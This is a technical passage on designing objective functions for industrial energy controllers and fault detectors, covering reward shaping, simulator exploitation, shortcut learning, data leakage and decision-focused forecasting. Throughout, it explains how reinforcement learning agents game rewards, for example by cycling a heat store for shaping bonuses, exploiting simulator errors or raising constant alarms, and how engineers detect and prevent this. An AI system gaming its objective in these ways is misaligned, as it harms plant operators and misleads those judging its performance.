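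For a heat store, the potential could be €30 per megawatt-hour stored. The table shows an agent that puts 5 MWh into an empty store, keeps it there for two hours and takes it out again. The discount factor is 0.99 per hour.

| Hour | Heat before | Heat after | Extra reward | Discounted to hour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 MWh | 5 MWh | €148.50 | €148.50 |
| 2 | 5 MWh | 5 MWh | −€1.50 | −€1.49 |
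| 3 | 5 MWh | 5 MWh | −€1.50 | −€1.47 |
| 4 | 5 MWh | 0 MWh | −€150.00 | −€145.54 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle itself. It gets extra reward early for filling the store and loses the same amount later.

Simpler bonuses do not have this property. If the designer pays €30 for every megawatt-hour charged and deducts nothing for discharging, the agent earns €150 per cycle and has a reason to fill and empty the store as often as it can. Paying €30 an hour for every megawatt-hour in the store rewards the agent for never using the heat. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between rewarding a level, as this bonus does, and rewarding an improvement. If the designer uses the formula but leaves out γ, the agent receives €150 for filling the store and pays back €150 three hours later, which discounting reduces to €145.54. It still makes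 a profit of €4.46 per cycle, and more if it holds the heat for longer.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, except one that amounts to multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular plant, but the designer has to show this from knowledge of that plant.

### Limits of the shaping theorem

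In an episode that ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on what the agent does. With 24 hourly steps, an agent that finishes with 5 MWh in the store keeps a bonus of about €118. This bonus effectively puts a value on stored energy at the end of the horizon, which the designer may not have intended. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode removes the bonus, because the shaping reward at the last step then cancels it.

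Removing the bonus also restores any fault in the original objective. If that objective counts nothing after midnight, the optimal policy is again to sell everything before then. The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the optimal policy, even when that policy is bad. For the same reason, shaping cannot correct a discount factor that is too low. Early in training, a potential might encourage an agent to charge a battery, but the optimal policy will still ignore a price peak that the discount factor has made worthless.

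The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, but real training stops after a limited time. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of the return of each action in each state. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and Ng and colleagues report substantial reductions in learning time. If the potential overvalues stored heat, however, the agent starts with a bad estimate that a short training run may not correct.

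Two agents trained with different potentials can therefore learn different policies, even though their optimal policies are the same. Engineers should compare such agents on the original reward, without the shaping term.

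## Exploiting errors in the simulator

A correct objective function can still produce a bad controller if the software evaluates it on an inaccurate model of the plant. Industrial controllers usually train or plan on a simulator or a learned model, and every model differs from the real plant in some way. Model exploitation means scoring well by taking advantage of those differences.

Suppose a real heat store mixes some of its hot and cold water each time it switches between charging and discharging, and the simulator leaves this out. A controller trained on the simulator can switch the store every few minutes without penalty, even if its reward penalises cold supply water at exactly the right weight, because the simulated water never gets cold. It would help to add the mixing to the simulator, but not to rewrite the reward.

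Engineers can tell a simulator error from a wrong objective by computing the objective from the real plant's measurements. If the controller scores well in simulation but badly on the plant, they should look for an error in the simulator. If it scores well on both but the operators are still unhappy, the objective is wrong. Model exploitation also fits the formal definition of reward hacking, with the simulated return as the proxy and the real return as the true objective.

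### Why searching finds the errors

An optimiser that searches for the lowest simulated cost tends to pick a plan whose cost the simulator underestimates. This usually does little harm if the errors are equally large for all plans. The risk is greater when errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, which is common because engineers mostly calibrate simulators with data from ordinary operation.

In an invented example, a simulator scores 200 daily plans for a heat plant. Half resemble the old rules, and half are unlike anything the plant has done. The errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed.

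| Plans | True cost per day | Standard deviation of error | Average lowest simulated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar plans | €100 | €1 | €97.50 |
| 100 unfamiliar plans | €105 | €5 | €92.50 |

An unfamiliar plan ranks first more than 99% of the time. The factory expects to pay about €92.50 a day but pays €105, more than any familiar plan would have cost. With only ten plans of each kind, an unfamiliar plan would rank first about 63% of the time. A more thorough search makes the bad choice more likely, even though the simulator's accuracy hasn't changed.

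In reinforcement learning, such errors can also accumulate, because an agent estimates the return of an action partly from its own estimate for the next step. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these estimates can be falsely optimistic in conditions the training data do not cover, and that the errors build up during training. This can happen even without a simulator, when an agent learns only from plant records.

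### The Darmstadt heat network in simulation and in reality

The heat network at the ETA Research Factory shows how much a simulation can differ from the real plant. Lademann and colleagues describe a simulator that models the physics of each machine and the plant's control logic. Its developers adjusted its parameters to match measured data. Over a two-day check, simulated electrical energy differed from the measured total by 6%, and gas energy by 5%.

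Those totals over two days can match when hourly errors cancel out, and they give little information about the temperature at the top of a tank, which the reward depends on. Several parameters also ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

The agent trained in this simulator on its weighted sum of costs and penalties. The table compares the agent with the factory's old rules over 90 simulated days and three real days.

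| | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean running time of CHP units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

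In both settings, the agent kept the heat store constantly active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second CHP unit. Lademann and colleagues say this made the system more stable, because the store slowed temperature changes. But the agent did not use the store to take advantage of changing electricity prices, which is one of the main reasons to have a heat store.

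They offer three connected explanations. The agent had no forecasts, so it could not easily anticipate good prices. The reward's weights and the delay before savings appear may have given it too little reason to plan for long-term costs. The discount factor also gave too little weight to future rewards. These explanations could explain why the agent missed good prices, but not why it did worse on the real plant, since all three also applied in simulation.

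Under the old rules, the plant cost slightly less to run than the simulator predicted, and the temperature shortfall was the same. Under the agent, the cost was 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour higher than in the simulator, and the shortfall was almost four times as large. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would a simulator that is less accurate when the agent runs the plant than when the old rules do.

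The trial was also too short to rule out chance. The researchers controlled the heat demand and the factory's operating mode, but not the temperatures in the stores when each run began. A cold store at the start could noticeably raise costs and the temperature shortfall over three days, but would hardly matter over 90 days. Lademann and colleagues report a performance gap between simulation and reality, but do not call it reward hacking or model exploitation.

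### Telling exploitation from ordinary model error

A useful first test would be to simulate both controllers again under the same conditions as the real three days, using the measured starting temperatures and the actual prices and demand. If the simulator were then wrong by a similar amount for both controllers, ordinary model error would be the better explanation. If the agent were exploiting the simulator, the error would be larger for the agent and would make its performance look better than it was.

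Engineers could test versions of the agent saved at different points in training. If later versions scored better in simulation but worse on the plant, the agent would be learning to exploit errors in the simulator. A second, more detailed simulator could replace some of the plant tests, as long as it does not share the first one's errors.

The strongest evidence of exploitation would come from finding a specific error in the simulator and correcting it. The constant switching of the store is an obvious candidate, though nothing published shows that it is simulated incorrectly. Engineers could switch the real store as often as the agent does for a few hours and compare the measured temperatures with the simulated ones. If the simulator were wrong, they could fix it and retrain the agent. Exploitation would be the likely explanation if the new agent stopped the constant switching and the old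 one lost its advantage in the corrected simulator.

Agents trained in simulation sometimes work well in the real world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that an agent trained in a simulated home kept a real home in Madrid within its comfort ranges with limited violations. The test took place in late March and early April, when strong sunshine helped heat the home, so it was probably easier than a winter test.

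### Keeping a plasma controller away from badly modelled conditions

Fusion researchers have had more success transferring controllers from simulation. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a simulator and ran them on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak, without further training. Each agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

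The researchers knew that their simulator represented some conditions badly, so they kept the agent out of them with what they call learned-region avoidance. The reward discouraged these conditions, and in some cases the simulation ended with a large negative reward. The ordinary reward was never negative, so the agent had nothing to gain by ending a run early.

When a coil's current changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage, the coil's power supply could get stuck and deliver no current for some time. The simulator used a simpler model of the supplies, with a fixed delay and voltage offsets. Degrave and colleagues therefore changed the reward to discourage currents near zero. The agent learned to request more voltage when it reversed a current, which kept the supplies from getting stuck on the real machine.

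They also varied the simulated plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution between training runs, within ranges taken from experimental data. The agent never received these values as inputs, so it had to learn a policy that worked across the whole range. The simulated sensors had delays and random noise like the real ones.

In the first test on TCV, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. The agents also produced several harder plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. These results show that the combined approach worked, but not how much each measure contributed.

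Some small errors remained even when the target was constant. Degrave and colleagues suggested giving the controller a memory to remove them, but warned that it might then adapt too closely to the simulator. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) instead gave the agent the current error and its accumulated total as inputs. With this and other changes, including a redesigned reward, they improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, and they report that experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated results.

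Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, put a similar correction outside the agent. If the plasma stays slightly below its target because the simulator misjudged a coil's effect, the error accumulates and gradually increases the correction. Their agent controlled the plasma's height in more than ten real experiments. In seven that they analysed, its average error was typically 1–5 mm, about the same as the existing controller's, and it put less demand on the coils. The simulator had predicted the same result.

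These controllers probably transferred better than the one in Darmstadt partly because of their task. A plasma controller has a target and receives measurements thousands of times a second, so it can quickly correct many effects of a modelling error. Once it is close to the target, it also has little more to gain from exploiting the simulator, whereas a controller that minimises cost is always rewarded for another saving, even one that exists only in the simulator.

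### Learning from plant records

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a plant's past records without letting it experiment on the plant. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to improve combustion in four Chinese coal-fired power stations. The data covered one to two years for each generating unit and included readings from more than 800 sensors. The reward gave a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to lower nitrogen oxide emissions. Safety limits were handled outside the reward, through a penalty whose weight adjusted automatically.

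The records alone might not have contained a better strategy than the operators already used. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on them to act as a simulator, but limited how far the agent could rely on it:

1. Starting from a recorded state, the simulator predicts what happens under the agent's policy.
2. The software repeats each prediction with small random changes to the inputs. If the results vary too much, it discards the prediction.
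3. A second network estimates how common the combination of state and action is in the records. If it is too rare, the software reduces the reward.
4. The agent trains on the real records together with the remaining simulated data.

The reduced reward in the third step is

r / (1 + κ(l − p))

where r is the predicted reward, p is a score for how common the combination is, l is the threshold below which it counts as rare, and κ sets the strength of the reduction. With κ at 5, a combination that scores 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. This formula works only when rewards are positive. Halving a reward of −10 gives −5, which would encourage the agent to seek out the conditions that the simulator knows least about.

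In six tests at two of the power stations, the maximum gain in combustion efficiency in each test ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The largest gain was from 93.34% to 93.99%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

However, each test lasted only about one to two hours, and none had a comparison period under ordinary operation. The reported gains also compare the starting value with the highest value reached. Because the measurement fluctuates, this overstates the gain, just as picking the lowest simulated cost overstates a saving. Human operators carried out the agent's recommendations, so the tests do not show how it would perform on its own.

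### Offline learning in a working data centre

The 2025 study by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues provides much stronger evidence. Their agent directly controlled air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large Chinese data centre, setting each unit's fan speed and cold-water valve every five minutes. The researchers had 15 to 20 months of records per room. The reward combined fan speed and valve opening with penalties for high air temperatures.

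The agent learned without a simulator. In simplified form, training chose the policy π that maximised the average over the records of

λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − inconsistency

Here Q is the estimated return of the agent's action in state s, and a is the action the old controller took in that state. The squared term keeps the agent's actions close to the recorded ones, and λ sets how far they may depart from those for a higher estimated return. The last term comes from a learned model of the room's temperatures that predicts each step forwards and backwards in time. If the two predictions do not cancel out for the agent's action, the model is probably unreliable for that action, and the action scores worse.

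The researchers measured the cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use. This share fell from about 4.4% to between 3.4% and 3.7% in the first room, and from 6.0% to between 4.9% and 5.2% in the second. These are savings of 14–21%. The researchers observed no violations of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

This measure has the same weakness as PUE, because energy used by fans inside the servers makes the ratio look better. That is unlikely to explain the savings, since in a two-day comparison the agent kept the air entering the servers slightly cooler than the old controller did. More seriously, the ratio leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could shift some energy use to that equipment. In two before-and-after tests, pump speed and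 water temperature hardly changed, but the researchers did not report the chillers' energy use.

The savings are also small compared with the whole site's power use. In the second room, the cooling units' average power fell from about 37 kW to 30 kW, while the servers drew about 600 kW. The largest percentage savings came from comparing autumn tests with the old controller's performance in May. Tests in May, within days of the old controller's runs, showed savings of 14–18%.

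The team also built a small test room with 22 servers and compared several methods there for six hours at each of three load levels. Two learning methods used little energy but broke the temperature limit. One of these was conservative Q-learning, which is designed to give low estimates to actions missing from the records, so a pessimistic method can still be unsafe on a real system. Zhan and colleagues' own method stayed within the limit throughout.

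### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism under uncertainty | Lowers the score of plans with unreliable predictions | Good plans that the model is unsure about |
| Staying near logged behaviour | Penalises actions that differ from the records | Improvements that require unfamiliar operation |
| Varied simulators | Trains one policy on many versions of the plant | Some performance on any single version |
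| Avoiding known bad regions | Penalises conditions that the simulator represents badly | Any benefit from operating there |
| Recalibration | Corrects the model with new plant data | Time on the real plant and further training |

Pessimism works only if the software can detect when a prediction is unreliable. For example, disagreement among Luo and colleagues' ten neural networks does not reveal an error that all ten share. The right amount of pessimism also depends on how accurate the learned simulator is. In the DeepThermal team's benchmark tests on a simulated running robot, a looser filter worked better when the learned simulator was accurate, and a stricter one worked better when it was not.

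Keeping an agent close to logged behaviour protects against simulator errors that nobody has identified. But if the old controller never used the heat store to respond to prices, the agent may never learn to do so.

Varying the simulator helps when engineers know which values are uncertain. Suppose one plan costs €90 a day if a heat store loses little heat and €130 if it loses a lot, while another costs €100 in both cases. Training equally on simulators of both cases favours the second plan. If the losses are small, the factory pays an extra €10 a day for protection it didn't need. If both simulators leave out the mixing caused by switching, neither plan's simulated cost will include it.

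Avoiding bad regions requires the most knowledge, because engineers have to know where the simulator is wrong. It suits equipment with a few well-understood problems, such as the tokamak's power supplies.

Of these remedies, only recalibration makes the model itself more accurate. It works best with data collected while the new controller is operating, since those are the conditions in which the model's errors matter. But after each correction, the retrained agent may exploit a different error, so engineers have to compare predicted and measured results again. Lademann and colleagues point out that plants also change as equipment ages or prices are restructured, and that each change may require a new round of modelling and training. The DeepThermal and data-centre teams designed their systems to be retrained every few months.

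These remedies can be combined, and a factory with good records and a rough simulator would probably benefit from several. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes adding simulated data to the company's records to cover conditions its data centres had not yet experienced. Meta had no measurements from those conditions to check the simulator against, so predictions about them call for the most caution.

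## Shortcuts in forecasting and fault detection

A model that only makes predictions can also score well without learning the intended task. Suppose a factory trains a model to recognise failing pumps by their vibration, and most of the failing pumps in its records stood in one noisy hall. The model can score well by recognising the noise of the hall, even on test data from the same records, but it will then miss a failing pump in a quieter building.

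In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Ordinary overfitting is easier to notice because an overfitted model does badly on test data drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Such a test cannot reveal a shortcut, because the misleading cue is in both the training and the test data.

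Geirhos and colleagues describe a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. When position no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than guessing. They also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Collecting more data rarely removes such cues.

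### How shortcuts differ from reward hacking

Reward hacking and shortcuts both raise the score on a proxy objective without achieving the true one. A controller hacks its reward by acting on the plant, for instance by letting the supply water cool, whereas a prediction model with a shortcut changes nothing in the plant and relies on a pattern already in the data.

Suppose a factory's pump records include a flag that technicians set when they take a pump out of service for repair. A fault detector trained on these records learns that the flag nearly always accompanies a fault, and might catch 95% of the faults in the test data. In use it gives almost no warning, because technicians set the flag only after someone has found the fault. This shortcut is caused by data leakage, which here means that the model relies on information it would not have when a warning is needed. Vieira, Bauler and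 colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, mention medical models with the same flaw, such as one that predicted sepsis from antibiotic use.

Now suppose the detector's alarms set the flag automatically, and the factory counts an alarm as correct if the flag is set at the end of the day. Every alarm then counts as correct, whether or not there is a fault. A model trained on old records is not rewarded for exploiting this, because training compares its predictions with labels that are already fixed. But an agent rewarded for each confirmed alarm would learn to raise alarms constantly, which would be reward hacking. Engineers can distinguish reward hacking from a shortcut by running the system on fixed records. A shortcut still produces a high score on those records, but reward hacking works only when the system's outputs can change what the factory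 records.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" more broadly, to include reward hacking by agents. The formal definition of reward hacking can also cover shortcuts if the test score is treated as the proxy and performance in use as the true objective. The distinction is therefore partly a convention, but it helps in choosing a fix. Fixing a shortcut requires different data, inputs or tests, while fixing reward hacking requires changing the reward or what the agent can influence.

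### The same bearings in training and test data

Bearings support the rotating shafts of motors, pumps and fans, and a damaged bearing changes how the machine vibrates. Many researchers test fault detectors on a public dataset from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). The dataset's makers cut small faults into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of each bearing, then recorded the vibration for about ten seconds at each of four motor loads.

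Researchers often cut these recordings into short segments and split the segments at random between training and testing. Others train on recordings made under some loads and test on the rest. Both methods put the same physical bearings in the training and test sets, so a model can identify a bearing by its individual vibration and assign the right label without learning how faults affect vibration.

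According to Vieira and colleagues, accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% in four earlier studies that used different bearings or fault sizes for training and testing. But keeping some bearings for the test also left fewer for training, which lowers accuracy by itself. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by training each model once and changing only the test data, using three datasets from CWRU and the universities of Paderborn and Ottawa.

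The table gives their results for a neural network that received the raw vibration signal. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random recording with a given fault above a random one without it, averaged over the fault types. Guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Unseen bearings | Known bearings, new condition | Unused part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 63% | 100% | 100% |
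| Paderborn | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Ottawa | 87% | 90% | 100% |

The new condition was a different load for CWRU, a different operating condition for Paderborn and a more severe fault for Ottawa. In the Ottawa test, only the severe faults came from known bearings, which may be why the score rose so little.

Each CWRU model trained on only three recordings, one for each type of fault, but got a perfect score on the same bearings at other loads. Higher scores than the 63% on unseen bearings are possible with this dataset. In a separate experiment with 12 faulty bearings for training, a tuned version of the network reached 75%, and a random forest (many simple decision trees combined) reached 85% using measurements that engineers had designed for the purpose.

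Leakage can therefore lead engineers to choose the wrong model. On the Paderborn data, Vieira and colleagues gave the network the vibration signal in three forms, which scored 54%, 61% and 77% on unseen bearings. On unused parts of the training recordings, all three scored about 99% or more, so an engineer would have seen no reason to prefer the one that did best on unseen bearings.

They also built an artificial dataset in which the best possible accuracy is known. Each simulated bearing has three readings that rise by 1.5 standard deviations when it is faulty, plus readings that only identify the bearing. With equal numbers of healthy and faulty bearings, no rule that relies on the fault alone can be right more often than

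Φ(1.5 · √3 / 2) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A standard statistical model, logistic regression, exceeded this limit when the test included bearings from the training data, which it could do only by recognising them. A small decision tree looked worse on that test. On new bearings it did better than logistic regression once the training data contained at least four bearings.

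### How common the problem is

Vieira and colleagues cite a review that found designs prone to this bias in 40 of 41 CWRU studies published between 2008 and 2020. They also examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not specify the split. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97%. This small sample gives no sign that the field has solved the problem.

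The evidence for the Paderborn dataset is less clear. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* found that accuracy differed by more than 40% depending on how the data were split. It rated only six of 55 earlier Paderborn studies as handling leakage properly, but identified just ten as likely to be affected. Some studies appear to have used different bearings for training and testing and still reported strong results, including 98.3% in the original Paderborn paper. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

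Tuning can also leak information from the test set. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) found many papers that do not explain how researchers chose their models' settings. If researchers picked the settings that gave the best test score, that score is too high even when the training and test sets contain different bearings.

### Hidden cues in image inspection

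Factories also use cameras to find defective products. Defects are rare and varied, so the software often learns only from images of good products. It then gives each new image an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the image is, and reports a defect when the score passes a threshold.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on a public collection of product images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) One simple method compares a new image pixel by pixel with the most similar images of good products and adds up the squared differences. It worked well for five of the 15 product types, including bottles and pills.

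The researchers then traced the anomaly scores back to the pixels. Most of each score came from the defect, but a noticeable part came from fine-grained patterns in the background. To test whether this mattered, they simulated switching to a better algorithm for shrinking the photographs after installation, a harmless change that smooths out fine detail. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. PatchCore is a more sophisticated method that uses a neural network.

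| Method | Original images | Better shrinking | Better shrinking, with blur filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of pixels | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

With the pixel method, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, although the images had improved. The background noise had raised every image's score, so without it all the scores fell and many defects no longer reached the threshold. Kauffmann and colleagues repaired both methods with a filter that blurs each image before the software scores it, so the score cannot depend on fine noise. Blurring could also hide a hairline crack, so a factory would need to test the filter on the smallest defects it needs to catch.

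These figures come from a simulated change and from the five product types on which the simple method did best, so they do not show how often inspection systems fail this way. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), Kauffmann and colleagues found that every type of detector they studied relied on misleading cues in at least some cases, and they reduced the problem by combining several detectors. They attribute the problem more to the learning methods than to the data. If they are right, collecting more images of the same kind will not remove it.

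### Information from the future

Models that forecast demand, prices or solar output can learn from data that should have been kept for testing. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a common mistake in data preparation that causes this. Suppose a model predicts the next hour's demand from the previous 24 hours. An engineer cuts a year of data into overlapping windows, then randomly assigns 80% of them to training. Each hour the model must predict in the test is then also an input in about 19 training windows, so a flexible model can partly memorise the answers. The engineer can prevent this by splitting the year by date before cutting the windows.

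*The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examines less obvious leaks in electricity market data. Weather services need time to compute a forecast, so a forecast started at midnight might not reach users until 5 a.m. If a database stores only the starting time, a model meant to forecast demand at 2 a.m. can train on weather data that nobody had at that hour. Engineers therefore need to know both when each value was published and what time it describes.

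Later corrections to data cause a similar problem. Economists have found that forecast errors can look deceptively low when researchers test on revised figures instead of those first published. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* also mentions a renewable-energy benchmark that replaces weather forecasts with reanalysis data (reconstructions of past weather). Every model gets the same information, so the comparison is fair, but all of them probably look more accurate than they would with real forecasts.

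Large forecasting models trained on many public datasets add another risk, because their training data may include the test data. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, relies on developers to report any overlap. Organisers could prevent the leak by keeping the test data secret or by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *fev-bench* considers both designs unsuitable for developing models, because secret data do not show developers where a model fails and waiting for outcomes can take months. The delay is a weaker objection for a plant that forecasts tomorrow's heat demand, since it can measure the actual demand within a day.

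### Splits, inputs and tests that expose shortcuts

Engineers should split the data to match how the factory will use the model. If the model will monitor new bearings, no bearing should appear in both training and test data. Many factories do not record which bearing is installed where, so Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor instead. A sensor can pick up vibrations from neighbouring bearings, so keeping nearby sensors in the same split, or holding out whole machines, is safer. A model intended for new sites needs a test on a site outside its training data, and a forecasting model needs a test on a later period.

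Strict splits leave fewer independent examples, so the results are noisier. In the Paderborn experiment, the average for unseen bearings was 54%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across different choices of held-out bearings. A single split can therefore make a poor model look good by luck. In their main experiments, Vieira and colleagues averaged over 100 splits. They also found that training on more bearings improved models even when the number of training samples stayed the same. A factory would probably gain more from a few recordings of each of many machines than from thousands of recordings of one machine.

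Engineers should also check whether each input would be available, with the same value, at the moment of prediction. This would rule out the maintenance flag and the late weather forecast. Harmless-looking inputs such as a machine's number can be shortcuts too. Engineers can test for this by training a simple model on the suspicious inputs alone. If the machine number and the date predict faults nearly as well as the full model does, the full model's high score is weak evidence that it has learned anything from the vibration. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such comparisons with models that cannot use the intended information.

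Some cues are part of the signal itself, such as the vibration of a particular bearing, so removing the known cues is not enough. Finding these shortcuts requires testing under changed conditions. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, defined six such tests on the CWRU and Paderborn data, changing the load, the measurement setup, the fault size, the operating condition, the origin of the damage (artificial or from wear) or the bearing. They found some of the tests nearly solved and others much harder.

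A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on the others. The test with a changed load, for example, uses the same bearings as the training data. Vieira and colleagues got perfect scores from a similar split, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that the model will work on new bearings. The most useful tests for a plant change something likely to change in practice, such as a sensor, a supplier or the season.

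### When the most accurate forecast costs more

Even a forecasting model without shortcuts can have the wrong objective, because mean squared error ignores the direction of an error.

In an invented example, an operator has to arrange capacity a day ahead for a demand D that is normally distributed around 100 MW, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Every megawatt of demand above the forecast q costs €50 an hour for emergency power. Every megawatt below it costs €10 for unused capacity. The expected hourly cost is

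50 · E[max(D − q, 0)] + 10 · E[max(q − D, 0)]

Raising the forecast by one megawatt saves €50 if demand turns out higher than q, and costs €10 if it turns out lower. The best forecast is the one at which these effects balance:

50 · P(D > q) = 10 · P(D < q)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, P(D < q) = 50 / (50 + 10) = 5/6. The operator should use the 5/6 quantile, which demand stays below five times out of six. In this example, it is 109.7 MW.

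| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (smallest error) | 10.0 MW | €239 |
| 109.7 MW (5/6 quantile) | 13.9 MW | €150 |
| 115 MW | 18.0 MW | €168 |

The best forecast for the operator has a 39% larger error and a 37% lower cost. An engineer can train a model to produce it by replacing the squared error with the pinball loss, which for this cost ratio is

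5 · (D − q) if D is above q, and q − D otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to fault alarms. If a missed fault costs five times as much as a false alarm, and the model's probabilities are reliable, it should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/6. Accuracy is a poor objective here because it counts both errors equally. If 1% of recordings contain a fault, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Catching more faults also means more false alarms, and how many more depends on the type of fault. In the Ottawa data, catching 90% of inner-ring faults meant false alarms on about 7% of the recordings without one, but the false alarm rate was 46% for faults in the cage that holds the balls.

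### Training a forecast on the cost of its decisions

A fixed ratio between the two costs is often too simple. A forecast that is 5 MW too low might cost almost nothing if a running generator has spare capacity, but a lot if the operator has to start another one. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) makes the same point and notes that operators in California may deliberately adjust demand forecasts to have more flexible capacity available.

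Decision-focused learning automates such adjustments by including the decision in the training:

1. The model makes a forecast.
2. An optimiser uses the forecast to plan which generators or batteries to run.
3. The training software calculates what this plan would have cost with the actual demand, prices or weather.
4. It works out how a small change in the forecast would have changed that cost, and adjusts the model to lower it.

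Donti, Amos and Kolter proposed an early version of decision-focused training for electricity in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (2017). In preliminary experiments on scheduling generators, it performed 38.6% better than a highly optimised conventional algorithm. It had no clear advantage when the conventional statistical model described the data perfectly, which the paper describes as rare. In that case, an optimiser given the correct probability of every outcome can already find the best plan. Real models always make some errors, and decision-focused training shifts them to where they do less harm to the resulting decisions.

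Recent results support this idea, but the gains can be small. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) found that decision-focused training cut operating costs by 2.8% on a small model of the German grid, although a standard measure of forecast error was 18.5% worse. Adding a term that rewarded accuracy improved the error measure by 12% but changed the cost by less than 0.1%.

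*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (2026) applied the method to a small local grid with a battery. In one case, the average error was 8% larger for demand and 57% larger for solar power than with conventional forecasts, but the operating cost was €875 lower. The model had learned to overestimate demand at critical times, so the battery was already charged when a peak came.

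*Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) used price forecasts to decide when a battery should buy and sell on India's day-ahead market. A plain average of three statistical forecasts did better on new data than every tested version of the paper's decision-focused method.

Part of the explanation is that a battery's profit depends mainly on the difference between prices, so decision-focused training does little to correct the general level of the forecasts. In an invented example, the price will be 40 at night and 90 in the evening, and the battery returns 80% of the energy it stores. A forecast of 85 and 135 is far too high but still leads to the right decision, because buying at 85 is profitable if the evening price is above 106. If the market has a price cap of 100 and the software lowers every forecast above it to 100, the evening forecast is closer to the truth, but the trade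 no longer looks profitable and the battery stays idle. The study recommends tying the forecast to a realistic price level before using it, and comparing it with strong statistical forecasts.

A forecast built for one decision can also be harmful in another. Suppose the operator's planning software in the earlier example already adds a 10 MW reserve to every forecast. With the ordinary forecast of 100 MW, the plan covers 110 MW and costs about €150 an hour. With the 5/6 quantile, it covers nearly 120 MW and costs about €203, because the plan allows for the same risk twice. Engineers can avoid this by including the reserve rule in the planning step during training and retraining the model when the rule or the costs change.

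## Writing an objective function step by step

An engineer can find many of the faults described so far by checking the objective on paper before training or running anything. Lademann and colleagues conclude from their work in Darmstadt that many difficulties in controlling industrial energy systems with reinforcement learning arise in formulating the problem, for example weighting the reward and handling delayed effects.

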